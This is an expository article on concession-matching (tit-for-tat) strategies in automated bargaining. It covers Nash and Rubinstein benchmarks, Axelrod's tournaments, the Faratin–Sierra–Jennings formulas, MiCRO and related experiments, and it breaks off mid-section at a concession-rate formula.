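# Tit-for-tat strategies in bargaining and how adaptive learners exploit them

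## Bargaining by exchanging offers, and what tit-for-tat means in it

In bargaining, parties who each want terms in their own favor try to agree on one deal. Each side would rather have a deal than none, but usually neither knows how much the other would concede. On each turn, a negotiator must decide how much to give up. One simple strategy is to concede about as much as the other side just did, and nothing if it didn't move. This is concession matching, the bargaining form of what game theorists call tit-for-tat, and designers of automated negotiators have used versions of it since the 1990s.

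Tit-for-tat is simple enough for an opponent to work out. Once the opponent knows that each concession it makes will bring an equal one in return, it can look for concessions that seem large but give up little it values. How much it can gain depends on details that the term "tit-for-tat" doesn't specify. The strategy's reputation for being hard to exploit comes from a different game and only partly applies to bargaining.

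### Offers, limits and deadlines

In the alternating-offers protocol, two parties take turns proposing deals. The party receiving an offer either accepts it, which ends the negotiation, or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. Suppose a seller opens at 100 but would go as low as 40, and the buyer would pay up to 90. The 40 and the 90 are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept in place of no deal. Any price between them leaves both parties better off, so there are 50 units to share, though neither party knows this.

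Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome. In the price example, it can be the money gained. At a price of 70, the seller gains 30 and the buyer 20. For deals with several issues, *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) uses the most common form, a weighted sum. Each party multiplies its weight for each issue by the share of that issue it receives, then adds up the results. Parties tend to keep their weights and reservation values private, because an opponent who knew them could push for the worst deal they would accept.

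The parties concede because of time pressure. If they reach a deadline without agreement, both get only the value of no deal, which Chang sets at zero. Many models also include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of the deal for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a deal worth 10 now is worth 9 a round later and 8.1 the round after that.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that if two perfectly informed players with the same discount factor $\delta$ can keep exchanging offers forever, the first proposer asks for a share $1/(1+\delta)$ of the surplus and the other accepts at once. At $\delta = 0.9$ the proposer keeps about 53%, which in the price example is a little above 66 if the seller proposes first. The split gets closer to even as the players become more patient.

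Real negotiators lack that information and fall back on rules of thumb. Some use a time-dependent strategy, which concedes on a fixed schedule whatever the opponent does. In Chang's version, with a constant that is usually zero left out, the utility that a party holds out for at time $t$ is

$$u(t) = P_{min} + (P_{max} - P_{min})\left(1 - (t/T)^{1/c}\right)$$

where $T$ is the deadline, $P_{max}$ and $P_{min}$ are the most and the least the party will ask for, and $c$ sets the pace. With ten rounds and $c = 1$, the seller comes down by 6 each round, from 100 to 40. With $c = 0.2$ it is still asking about 98 at half time; negotiation researchers call this type a Boulware. With $c = 5$ it has already come down to about 48 by then, which makes it a Conceder. The alternative is to let the opponent's behaviour set the pace, and tit-for-tat belongs here.

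### What counts as a fair deal

A deal lies on the Pareto frontier if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. In the price example, every price from 40 to 90 is on the frontier because the buyer and seller are dividing a fixed sum, so each unit more for the seller is one unit less for the buyer.

With several issues, the parties can also waste value. Suppose a learner, an agent that adjusts its offers and acceptances from experience, bargains with a matching agent over three divisible issues, X, Y and Z. The learner values them at 1, 2 and 3, the matching agent values them at 3, 2 and 1, and both get zero if they reach no deal. We can trace the frontier by starting with the matching agent holding everything, then transferring issues to the learner in the order in which the matching agent loses the least value for each unit the learner gains: Z, then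 Y, then X.

| The learner receives | Learner's utility | Matching agent's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Z and half of Y | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Z and Y | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| everything | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| half of each issue | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The frontier consists of straight lines joining (0,6), (3,5), (5,3) and (6,0), with the learner's utility listed first. Splitting every issue evenly gives (3,3), which looks even-handed, but both parties could get one more unit of utility at (4,4).

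In 1950 the mathematician John Nash used a short list of axioms to argue that rational bargainers should choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. In the three-issue example this Nash point is (4,4). In the price example the product $(p-40)(90-p)$ peaks at a price of 65, where each side gains 25. Rubinstein's players reach essentially the same deal in a different way, and the two results remain the usual standards for comparison. For example, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a framework for negotiation between agents built on large language models, bases its efficiency benchmark on Rubinstein's result. There are other definitions of fairness, but Nash's has the practical merit of picking the same deal whatever units the parties use for their utilities.

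### Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma

Tit-for-tat became famous through the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit programs for a tournament of this game and reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of themselves. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the shortest entry, scored the highest total. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. It also won a second, larger tournament, whose entrants had read the analysis of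 the first. Axelrod attributed its success mainly to its being nice (it is never the first to defect), provokable (it answers a defection immediately) and forgiving (it returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does).

Later work has narrowed the claim. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original program code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31%. The relative did better than tit-for-tat when the researchers randomly flipped one move in a hundred. In a field of 272 strategies, trained strategies took most of the top places. The results also depend on the tournament's format. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the scores from the first tournament to replay it with three groups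 of five and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, while the original runner-up won 30%.

Tit-for-tat can never fall more than 5 points behind any single opponent, whatever other strategies are in the field. An opponent gets ahead only by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates, which puts it 5 points up. Tit-for-tat then defects until the opponent cooperates, which gives tit-for-tat 5 points and the opponent none, so the scores are level again. Only then can the opponent take another 5-point lead. An opponent that defects in all 200 rounds finishes with 204 points to tit-for-tat's 199.

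### When tit-for-tat is unbeatable

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, determined how far this protection extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma to other symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same actions and the same payoff function. They assumed an opponent who has unlimited patience and foresight, makes no mistakes, and knows exactly what the tit-for-tat player will do. They call tit-for-tat "essentially unbeatable" if even this opponent can never get ahead, over any number of rounds, by more than the largest payoff gap possible in a single round.

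They prove that tit-for-tat has this property if and only if the game is an exact potential game. In such a game, there is a single function of the players' actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. For symmetric games, an equivalent condition that is easier to use is that each action $x$ has a fixed score $f(x)$ such that $\pi(x,y) - \pi(y,x)$ always equals $f(x) - f(y)$, where $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff to a player who chooses $x$ against $y$. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting has a score of 5 and cooperating 0.

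The "if" half of the proof is then a short sum. Let the opponent play $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. Tit-for-tat opens with some action $y_0$ and afterwards plays $x_{t-1}$ in round $t$, so the opponent's total lead is

$$[f(x_0) - f(y_0)] + [f(x_1) - f(x_0)] + \dots + [f(x_T) - f(x_{T-1})] = f(x_T) - f(y_0)$$

The opponent gives back each advantage before gaining the next, so the intermediate gains and losses cancel and its final lead is at most one round's gap.

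The cancellation fails when actions beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Duersch and his co-authors describe a game with three actions, A, B and C. An opponent who cycles through them in that order loses 1 point to tit-for-tat when moving to B, gains 10 when moving to C and loses 1 when returning to A. The opponent's lead therefore grows by 8 points every three rounds for as long as the game lasts. No such circle can form with only two actions, so tit-for-tat is safe in every symmetric two-by-two game. It is also safe in many standard economic models, including contributions to a public good and competition between two firms with linear demand.

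*Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that in infinitely repeated games, tit-for-tat forces the two players' expected payoffs to be equal in exactly this class. From a builder's perspective, I think this matters more than the bound.

 An opponent that maximises its own average payoff then maximises tit-for-tat's as well, so its greed does the tit-for-tat player no harm.

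Copying is also safer here than predicting. Duersch and colleagues point out that common belief-learning rules, which forecast the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, lack this protection in games that reward a player for committing first. If the opponent keeps playing the leader's action, the forecaster learns to give way.

### What changes in bargaining

Bargaining meets almost none of the theorem's conditions. The proof adds up the payoffs from each round of the prisoner's dilemma, but a negotiation has only one payoff, when somebody accepts an offer. If the seller matches concessions, the buyer can raise its bid by 5, wait for the seller to come down by 5, and accept, which leaves the seller no next round in which to respond. Treating the whole negotiation as a single round makes the bound useless, because the largest gap in a single round is then the entire surplus, and the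 bound only rules out losing more than that.

Concessions in bargaining also vary in size, so a player can match them in more than one way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player either cooperates or defects, and the opponent can copy that move exactly. But when the seller drops from 100 to 90, a buyer whose last bid was 30 might match the amount and bid 40, or match the percentage and bid 33. It is also unclear whether the seller has conceded anything, since this buyer would never have paid more than 90.

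Hidden preferences make the problem worse. Suppose both parties in the three-issue example open by demanding everything, and the learner then gives up its claim to X, which is worth 1 to the learner and 3 to the matching agent. If the matching agent returns what it has received, it gives up 3 units of its own utility by conceding Y and Z. The two demands are then compatible, and the deal is (5,3). If it instead returns what the learner has sacrificed, it gives up 1 unit by conceding Z. Only Y is still in dispute, and halving it leads to the Nash point of (4,4). Both replies are tit-for-tat. To choose the one that leads to (4,4), the matching agent would have to know what X is worth to the learner, but it sees only the offer. The exact formulas for matching differ mainly in how they measure a concession.

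"Iterated" bargaining also has two meanings: many offers within one negotiation, or many negotiations between the same two parties. The usual matching rules use recent offers from the current negotiation and start afresh in the next. A learner gathers much of its experience across negotiations, including simulated ones in training. It can try a stubborn opening in one and a soft opening in another, then keep whichever got the better result. A matching agent with no memory between negotiations cannot punish the learner for what it did in the last one. If the agent did remember past negotiations, each would act as one round in something like Axelrod's repeated game.

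### Beating an opponent and exploiting it

A player beats an opponent by finishing with the higher score, and exploits it by using knowledge of its rule to gain more than the fair benchmark at its expense. A player can beat an opponent without exploiting it. In Axelrod's first tournament, the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint show one entry, listed as JO, beating tit-for-tat by 230 points to 225. Steady cooperation would have given each of them 600 points, 370 more than JO scored.

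Duersch and his co-authors make a similar point with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get nothing. Their imitator starts by swerving and copies the opponent only when the opponent has just done better. An opponent that maximizes its lead drives straight, wins the first round by 3, and then crashes with the imitator in every later round. An opponent that maximizes its own total swerves every time, and the two finish level.

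In bargaining, comparing the two agents' scores may be meaningless. Doubling the matching agent's weights in the three-issue example to 6, 4 and 2 doesn't change its preferences, because only the ratios between its weights affect which deals it prefers. But the deal that scored (5,3) now scores (5,6), so the learner seems to have lost. The Nash point becomes (4,8), which is the same division as before, and the matching agent still scores a quarter less than it would there.

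We therefore need two measures. The first is the matching agent's shortfall, which is its utility at the Nash point minus its utility in the actual deal. The second is the learner's gain, which is its utility from its best response minus its utility from plain play. The best response is the plan that gives the learner the most utility against the known rule. In plain play, the learner makes offers that reflect its real preferences and ignores what it knows about the rule. If plain play leads to (4,4) and the best response leads to (5,3), both measures equal 1.

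Either number alone can be misleading. If talks collapse, the matching agent's shortfall is 4, but the learner has gained nothing and nobody has exploited anyone. If plain play leads to the wasteful even split of (3,3) and the best response leads to (4,4), the learner gains 1, but so does its opponent. A move from (3,3) to (5,3) is harder to judge. The learner gains 2, the whole benefit of the better deal, and ends above its benchmark, while the matching agent ends 1 below its own benchmark but no worse off than under plain play.

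## Rules for matching an opponent's concessions

Before a program can match an opponent's concessions, its designer has to decide what counts as a concession, whose utility to measure it in, how many past offers to consider, and how to reciprocate. In the price example, with 50 units to share, just choosing between percentages and amounts changes the deal by about 10 units.

### Whose utility to measure in

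When the opponent changes its offer, both parties' utilities change, usually by different amounts. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, point out that either the opponent's loss of utility or the agent's gain could count as the "nice" move that tit-for-tat has to return. The agent can likewise reply by giving up some of its own utility or by offering the opponent more, so there are four ways to reciprocate.

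The three-issue example shows how much they differ. X, Y and Z are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the learner and 3, 2 and 1 to the matching agent. The learner again starts by giving up X. Suppose the matching agent keeps X and, where it has a choice, concedes the issue the learner wants most.

| Agent measures the concession in | Agent repays it in | Amount | Agent concedes | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
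| its own utility | its own utility | 3 | Y and Z | nothing |
| its own utility | the learner's utility | 3 | Z | Y |
| the learner's utility | its own utility | 1 | Z | Y |
| the learner's utility | the learner's utility | 1 | a third of Z | Y and the rest of Z |

Baarslag and his co-authors used the agent's own utility for both steps in Nice Tit for Tat, which they built for the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest between negotiation programs. They chose this method because an agent has access to its own utility function. The other three methods rely on estimates of the opponent's utility function, which the researchers consider inherently unreliable.

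In the table, though, this choice loses the agent the most, because it gives up the full value it places on X. The agent can also concede too little. If the learner had given up Z, which it values at 3, the agent would have gained only 1 and might have offered half of Y in return. Half of Y is worth only 1 to the learner, so a generous opponent would get a poor return on its concession.

Baarslag and colleagues noticed a related problem with mirroring. If the opponent offers the agent half of its maximum utility, the agent gives up half in return and settles for the other half. They call this "far too nice", because many of the competition's scenarios have deals that give both sides much more. The learner's concession of X is such a case, since it offers the agent 3 out of 6 when both sides could get 4. Their agent therefore aims for an estimate of the Nash point, which requires a model of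 the opponent's preferences.

### One issue at a time, or the whole offer

When a negotiation covers several issues, the agent can match concessions issue by issue or match the offer as a whole. If it matches issue by issue, it answers a concession on price with a concession on price, and the parties never trade an issue that matters to one of them for an issue that matters to the other. For example, if the learner concedes evenly on X, Y and Z and the agent matches the amount on each, they split every issue in half and reach the wasteful deal at (3,3).

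Lee and Chang (2008), in *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, suggest applying the rule to the value of the whole offer. The agent calculates how much more utility it would get from the opponent's latest offer than from the previous one, lowers its own target utility accordingly, and picks an offer close to that target.

Many offers can have the same value to the matching agent, so it still has to choose among them. Giving up Y and Z lowers the agent's utility by 3 and raises the learner's by 5. Giving up X also lowers the agent's utility by 3, but raises the learner's by only 1. A rule that measures only the agent's own utility treats these two concessions as equal.

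### Three formulas from the 1990s

In *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* (1997), Sierra, Faratin and Jennings proposed three matching rules for programs that negotiate over services. One of their cases was British Telecom's process for quoting the price of a customer's network, in which separate agents would act for the sales, design, legal and surveying departments. They recommended imitating the opponent when an agent is under little pressure to agree, arguing that this protects the agent from exploitation. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) restated the rules with some changes, and later researchers usually start from that version.

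All three rules work on a single number, such as a price. Let $b_k$ be the opponent's offer in round $k$ and $a_k$ the matching agent's reply to it. **Relative tit-for-tat** copies the percentage change:

$$a_k = a_{k-1} \times \frac{b_{k-\delta}}{b_{k-\delta+1}}$$

The lag $\delta$, a whole number of at least 1, sets how far back the agent looks for the move it copies. With $\delta = 1$, the agent responds to the opponent's latest move. If a buyer raises its bid from 120 to 140, a seller asking 200 will multiply its price by 120/140 and ask about 171.

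**Random absolute tit-for-tat** copies the amount and adds some noise:

$$a_k = a_{k-1} + (b_{k-\delta} - b_{k-\delta+1}) + (-1)^s R(M)$$

Here $R(M)$ is a random whole number from 0 to $M$, and $s$ is 0 or 1 and determines whether the noise is positive or negative. Without noise, the same seller would come down by 20 and ask 180. Sierra and colleagues added the noise to help agents escape local minima, where the exchange of offers gets stuck.

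Noise that always moves the agent's offer toward the opponent's can restart stalled talks. Lee and Chang instead choose whichever sign for the noise benefits the agent. An opponent that also matches concessions will treat this as a retreat and retreat in turn, so the gap between them can grow.

**Averaged tit-for-tat** looks back over a window of $\gamma$ moves:

$$a_k = a_{k-1} \times \frac{b_{k-\gamma}}{b_k}$$

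With $\gamma = 1$ this is the same as relative tit-for-tat with a lag of one. The formula here is the one in the 1998 paper and in Lee and Chang. The 1997 paper prints a different fraction. When the window is two moves long, that fraction always equals 1, so an agent using it would never change its offer.

Even the later version doesn't compute an average, because its fraction is the opponent's total change over the window. The agent matches that total every round, so it matches each concession $\gamma$ times. Lee and Chang trace a seller with a window of three who has come down to 270 while the buyer has bid 100, 110, 120 and 130. As the buyer keeps raising its bid by 10, the seller asks for 208, then 163, then 130, and the buyer accepts. They prove that a seller using this rule eventually concedes more than a seller using relative tit-for-tat, as long as the buyer keeps conceding. Taking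 the $\gamma$-th root of the fraction would give a true average, and the seller in the example would then ask for 247, 228 and 212.

Each formula produces a target. If the target falls outside the agent's acceptable range, the agent uses the nearest limit instead. The seller in the price example therefore never asks less than 40, however much the buyer concedes.

The limits can make an agent concede for nothing when its opponent retreats and then returns to its earlier offer. Suppose the seller's upper limit is its opening price of 100, it matches absolute amounts, and the buyer drops its bid from 30 to 20. The seller's target rises to 110, but the seller still asks 100. When the buyer returns to 30, the seller comes down to 90. It has lost 10, or 33 if it matches percentages, although the buyer has only restored its original bid. A builder can avoid this by storing the unrestricted target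 and applying the limits only to the offer the agent sends.

Relative and absolute matching need $\delta + 1$ offers from the opponent before the agent can use them, and averaged matching needs $\gamma + 1$. In the 1997 version, the agent holds its opening offer until it has received that many. A constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 sets how far into its range the agent opens, so a seller with a range of 40 to 100 opens at 100 if $\kappa = 0$ and at 85 if $\kappa = 0.25$.

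Faratin and his co-authors expected agents to combine matching with other rules. Their agents can take a weighted average of the offers that several rules produce and change the weights during the talks. If a time-dependent schedule gives an asking price of 98 and the matching rule gives 94, a seller who gives the schedule three times as much weight asks 97.

### Where the offers meet

An agent in the 1997 model accepts an offer if it is at least as good as the counteroffer it was about to make, so the price of a deal depends on where the two sequences of offers cross. The derivation below isn't in the 1997 paper or in Lee and Chang, though both contain its first step. It assumes a lag of one, no noise, limits that never take effect, and an opponent who speaks first in each round.

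Under relative matching, multiplying both sides of the formula by $b_k$ gives

$$a_k b_k = a_{k-1} b_{k-1} = \dots = a_1 b_1$$

The product of the two offers stays the same throughout. If they meet at a price $p$, then $p^2 = a_1 b_1$, so $p = \sqrt{a_1 b_1}$, the geometric mean of the opening offers. Under absolute matching, the sum stays the same instead:

$$a_k + b_k = a_{k-1} + b_{k-1} = \dots = a_1 + b_1$$

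The offers then meet at $p = (a_1 + b_1)/2$, the midpoint.

In the price example, suppose the seller opens at 100 and the buyer at 30. Relative matching leads to a price of $\sqrt{3000}$, or about 54.8, and absolute matching leads to 65. If the buyer raises its bid by 5 each round, the talks go as follows.

| Round | Buyer's bid | Seller's reply, relative | Seller's reply, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
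| 1 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 35 | 85.7 | 95 |
| 3 | 40 | 75 | 90 |
| 4 | 45 | 66.7 | 85 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 | 55 | accepts 55 | 75 |
| 7 | 60 | | 70 |
| 8 | 65 | | accepts 65 |

The relative matcher sells at 55 rather than 54.8 only because the buyer moves in steps of 5. It has come down by 45, while the buyer has come up by 25. The price of 65 is also the Nash point, partly by luck. Each party opened 60 away from its own reservation value, so the midpoint between the openings is the same as the midpoint between the reservation values.

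Neither meeting point depends on how the opponent gets there. If the steps are small enough, the opponent can concede quickly or slowly, or retreat and come back, and the price will be the same. The same cancellation protects tit-for-tat in Duersch and colleagues' proof, but here it makes the price depend entirely on the two opening offers, which gives the opponent a reason to open low.

Lee and Chang prove that a seller who matches percentages reaches the midpoint before the buyer does. In their example, the seller opens at 300, comes down to 290 unprompted, and then matches a buyer who starts at 100 and rises by 10 a round. The formula therefore uses 290 instead of 300 and predicts a price of $\sqrt{290 \times 100}$, or about 170. The buyer accepts the seller's final ask of 171, which is below the 200 midpoint of their opening offers.

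When the buyer matches the seller's concessions by percentage, the result favors the buyer, because 10% of a high price is more money than 10% of a low one. Percentage matching helps whoever wants a lower price, since the geometric mean of two different positive numbers is always below their midpoint.

This makes relative matching sensitive to how the parties describe the deal. Suppose the buyer and seller in the price example negotiate over a discount from a list price of 130. The seller opens with a discount of 30 and the buyer demands 100. The product is again 3,000, so they meet at a discount of 54.8, which is a price of 75.2. The openings and the rule are unchanged, but the result now favors the seller instead of the buyer. Absolute matching gives a price of 65 either way. Relative matching also fails if the buyer's first bid is zero, because any positive second bid makes the fraction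 zero and moves the seller to its lower limit.

Applying the rule to utility instead of price doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the parties are dividing a fixed sum worth 1, the agent opens by asking for $1-w$, and the opponent opens by offering it $w$. Relative matching leads the agent to accept $\sqrt{w(1-w)}$, which is less than one half unless the openings already agree. With $w = 0.1$, the agent gets 0.3. Measured in the agent's utility, its demand is higher than the opponent's offer, so matching percentages makes the agent concede more than the opponent does. Absolute matching gives the agent one half, which is fair when the sum is fixed, but Baarslag and his co-authors found that result too nice when better deals are available.

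A longer lag helps the matching agent a little, because the opponent has to move further before the agent responds. If $\delta = 2$ and the relative matcher in the table holds at 100 for the first two rounds, it sells at 60 instead of 55.

The constant product also determines whether a matching buyer will reach a deal with a seller on a fixed schedule. If the seller will go no lower than $L$, the offers cross when $a_1 b_1 > L^2$. In the price example, they cross because 3,000 is greater than 1,600. Had the buyer opened at 15, it would have bid only 37.5 when the seller reached 40, and the talks would have failed. Sierra and colleagues reverse this inequality because a step in their proof treats a buyer as preferring the higher of two prices.

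### MiCRO, which counts offers instead of measuring them

MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) depends only on whether the opponent has made a new offer, whereas the rules so far all depend on the size of the opponent's concession. Dave de Jonge introduced it in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) as a benchmark for more complicated negotiators. His *MiCRO Agent 2022* (2022) describes it in two pages.

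Before the talks begin, the agent lists every possible offer from best to worst for itself. It then keeps two counts: $n$, the number of different offers it has received, and $m$, the number of different offers it has made. On each turn:

1. If $m \le n$, the agent's next candidate is the best offer on its list that it hasn't yet made.
2. If $m > n$, it has no new candidate, and the lowest offer it is willing to make is the last new one it made.
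3. It accepts the opponent's offer if that is at least as good for it as the candidate in step 1 or the lowest offer in step 2.
4. Otherwise, it proposes the new candidate if it has one, and repeats a randomly chosen earlier offer if it doesn't.

Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, also include the agent's reservation value. The agent never accepts an offer below this value, and it repeats its old offers when it has no new ones left above the value.

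Suppose the seller in the price example uses MiCRO, and prices move in steps of 5. Its list runs 100, 95, 90 and so on.

| Buyer's bid | $n$ | $m$ before reply | Seller's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 45 | 2 | 1 | 95 |
| 45 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| 45 | 2 | 3 | 100, 95 or 90 at random |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | 85 |
| 70 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | accepts 75 |

The seller cuts its price by 5 when the buyer raises its bid from 30 to 45, and by 5 again when the buyer goes from 50 to 70. A seller that matched the absolute size of each concession would have accepted the bid of 70, because its next price would have been 60.

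The seller also makes a new offer in the third row, although the buyer has only repeated an old one. De Jonge informally summarizes MiCRO as answering repeats with repeats, but the condition $m \le n$ allows it to get one offer ahead. MiCRO needs this allowance because under $m < n$ it could never open the talks, and two copies with equal counts would each wait for the other to move.

MiCRO doesn't check whether a new offer is a concession. When a negotiation covers several issues, the opponent can make an offer that is worse for MiCRO than its previous one and still get a new offer in return. Each offer still has a downside for the opponent, because it has to propose a deal that MiCRO might accept.

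The pace also depends on how many offers there are and how each party ranks them. If one side likes many offers almost equally, it can concede from one to the next and lose little, while the other side loses much more with each concession.

#### More than two parties

Aguilera-Luzon and his co-authors extend MiCRO to talks in which everyone has to agree. The parties take turns either accepting the latest offer or making another. Each opponent has its own count, so the agent needs a new definition of $n$. The researchers considered using the largest, the mean, or the smallest of these counts.

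An agent with several opponents can count the different offers each has made and match the largest count, the mean or the smallest. The largest was rejected because two agents using it keep responding to each other's new offers even when a stubborn third party offers nothing, and they may end up proposing a deal that is excellent for the third party and poor for themselves. The mean has a weaker version of the same problem. If one opponent has made 9 different offers and the other only 1, the mean is 5, and the agent will go on to its sixth offer. An agent that uses the smallest count never gets more than one offer ahead of the least cooperative party, but a single stubborn party can then stop everyone from making new offers.

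The smallest count can also cause a deadlock among parties who are all willing to concede. Suppose agents 1 and 3 have made more offers than agent 2, so both are waiting for agent 2 to make a new one. Agent 1 repeats an old offer. Agent 2 is ready to make a new offer but prefers agent 1's, so it accepts that instead. Agent 3 rejects agent 1's offer and repeats one of its own. No one has made a new offer, so the counts haven't changed and the same thing can happen again.

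Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues fix this by counting every different offer that an agent has made or accepted, arguing that agreeing to a deal is as much of a concession as proposing it. Agent 2's acceptance then raises its count, and the others resume. The issue never comes up with two parties, because the first acceptance ends the talks.

### Information, noise and deadlock

Among these rules, MiCRO needs the least information about preferences. The agent only has to know which of any two offers it prefers. For absolute matching on whole offers, it also has to know by how much, and relative matching requires a meaningful zero as well. But a MiCRO agent has to list and sort every possible offer. It must first divide a continuous price into steps, and the list can be very long if the negotiation covers many issues. For a single price, absolute matching needs no list or utility function, and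 its result doesn't depend on where the parties start counting.

Absolute and relative matching both recover well from misread offers. If the agent reads a bid of 40 as 50, it concedes too much, but when it reads the next bid correctly, it detects a smaller rise or even a retreat and corrects itself. Only errors in the first and most recent offers affect its position. A misread offer moves MiCRO by at most one step, but MiCRO never reverses that step because its counts only go up. An opponent that makes random offers will therefore gradually move it down its list.

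Under random absolute matching, the noise that an agent adds to its own offers accumulates in the sum that would otherwise stay constant, rather than cancelling in this way. If $M = 5$ and every whole number from 0 to 5 is equally likely, six replies with noise of the same sign shift the sum by 15 on average and the meeting price by 7.5, which is large relative to the whole surplus of 50.

All the matching formulas can stall when both sides use them. If neither party has conceded, each copies the other's change of zero, and Sierra and colleagues note that the two may negotiate forever unless there is a time limit. At least one party therefore needs a rule for making the first concession. Once one makes an unprompted concession, two absolute matchers bargaining over a single price will keep conceding by that amount until they meet.

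When a negotiation covers several issues, agents that match each other's concessions may fail to reach a deal even after one of them starts conceding. Lee and Chang simulated 26,244 two-issue negotiations for each pair of rules, varying the parties' weights and how they valued each issue. Two absolute matchers reached a deal within 200 rounds in 58% of cases. Two relative matchers did so in 77%, and two averaged matchers in almost all, which fits with how much agents concede under the averaged rule. When at least one agent followed a time-dependent schedule, nearly every negotiation ended in a deal.

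Lee and Chang's explanation is that a sincere concession may be worth little to the opponent, who then concedes little in return, and the two begin to punish each other. Their noise term may also have contributed, because they define it to favor the agent that adds it.

MiCRO avoids this spiral because it doesn't react to how much an offer is worth. Two copies keep moving down their lists of offers until they agree or run out of acceptable ones. De Jonge considers it very hard to exploit, but also unable to take advantage of weaker opponents. If its opponent stops making new offers, MiCRO stops too and lets the deadline pass.

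In Faratin and his co-authors' framework, an agent that must reach a deal can shift the weight from matching its opponent's concessions to a time-dependent schedule as the deadline approaches. The 1997 paper proves that if both parties follow such schedules to the same deadline, and their acceptable ranges overlap, they will always agree on a price. The drawback is that the agent will eventually concede to an opponent who only waits.

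## How matching performs against fixed opponents and among people

Matching is meant partly to teach the opponent that concessions bring concessions. Many tests of negotiating programs rule this out by using fixed opponents, which follow the same rule throughout, whichever agent they face. Such opponents can't learn to exploit a matching agent or to cooperate with one.

### The 1998 experiments

Faratin and colleagues tested their three matching rules in simulations where one client buying a service haggled over its price with one server selling it. The researchers drew the two price ranges at random but always made them overlap, so a deal was always possible.

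Nine groups of tactics played each other in two hundred of these settings. Three groups used the matching rules. Three conceded on a schedule set by the deadline: a Boulware, a Conceder, and a linear tactic that conceded at an even pace. The other three conceded according to how many offers the parties had exchanged. The matching agents followed a time-dependent schedule until they had enough offers to copy, which also let them make the first concession.

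An agent scored 1 for a deal at its best price and 0 for a deal at its reservation price or no deal. The benchmark was the score each party would have received if both had honestly declared their reservation prices and split the overlap. In the price example, that would be a deal at 65, the Nash point.

With long deadlines, the tactics that conceded at a roughly even pace had the highest average scores, followed closely by the matching rules. Boulwares scored well when they reached a deal but did so far less often. Only the even-paced tactics came close to the honest split or beat it, while Conceders scored lowest and fell furthest short. Because the two sides were dividing a fixed sum, a tactic could beat the split only when its opponent fell short of it.

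When the researchers shortened the deadlines, most tactics made fewer deals and several changed rank. Boulwares fell below Conceders, as did two of the tactics based on the number of offers. The matching rules stayed near the same rank, about fourth with long deadlines and about third with short ones. A matcher follows its opponent's pace, so it speeds up when its opponent does. Faratin and his co-authors concluded that an even pace works best whatever the deadline, and that imitation is the next best choice.

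They also remark that imitative tactics can at best equal the best of the others. The bargaining formulas don't guarantee this. A buyer that matches percentages ends up below the midpoint of the opening offers, so it can do better than the seller it is copying.

This bias toward buyers appeared in the experiment's first runs, where clients scored higher than servers with every tactic. The researchers hadn't expected this and suspected percentage matching. When they replaced the matching rules with three more Boulware tactics, the gap shrank. The rest of the gap came from always letting the client move first, and it disappeared when they chose the first mover at random. For the later runs, they restored the matching rules and kept the random order, which removed only the bias from moving first.

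In another experiment, the client always opened with a cautious low bid, while the server opened near the top or the bottom of its range. Servers that opened high had higher average scores, although the talks took longer. A high opening helps a matching agent because equal concessions lead to the midpoint between the two opening offers. If the seller in the price example opens at 80 instead of 100 against a bid of 30, absolute matching leads to a price of 55 instead of 65.

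The favorable ranking of the matching rules depends on the opponents they faced. Six of the nine groups conceded regardless of what the opponent gave up, so a matcher usually met an opponent that would keep conceding. The researchers reported averages over all opponents and left the analysis of individual pairings for later. In Lee and Chang's simulations, pairs of matchers often failed to agree, which suggests that the averages could hide poor results in some pairings. The 1998 experiments also covered only price, so they couldn't show whether matchers miss trades between issues.

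### Conceding to soft and hard opponents

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, measured how far 13 agents conceded to one soft opponent and one hard one. Their concession rate is

$$CR = \frac{1 - \max(MIN,\ FYU)}{1 - FYU}$$

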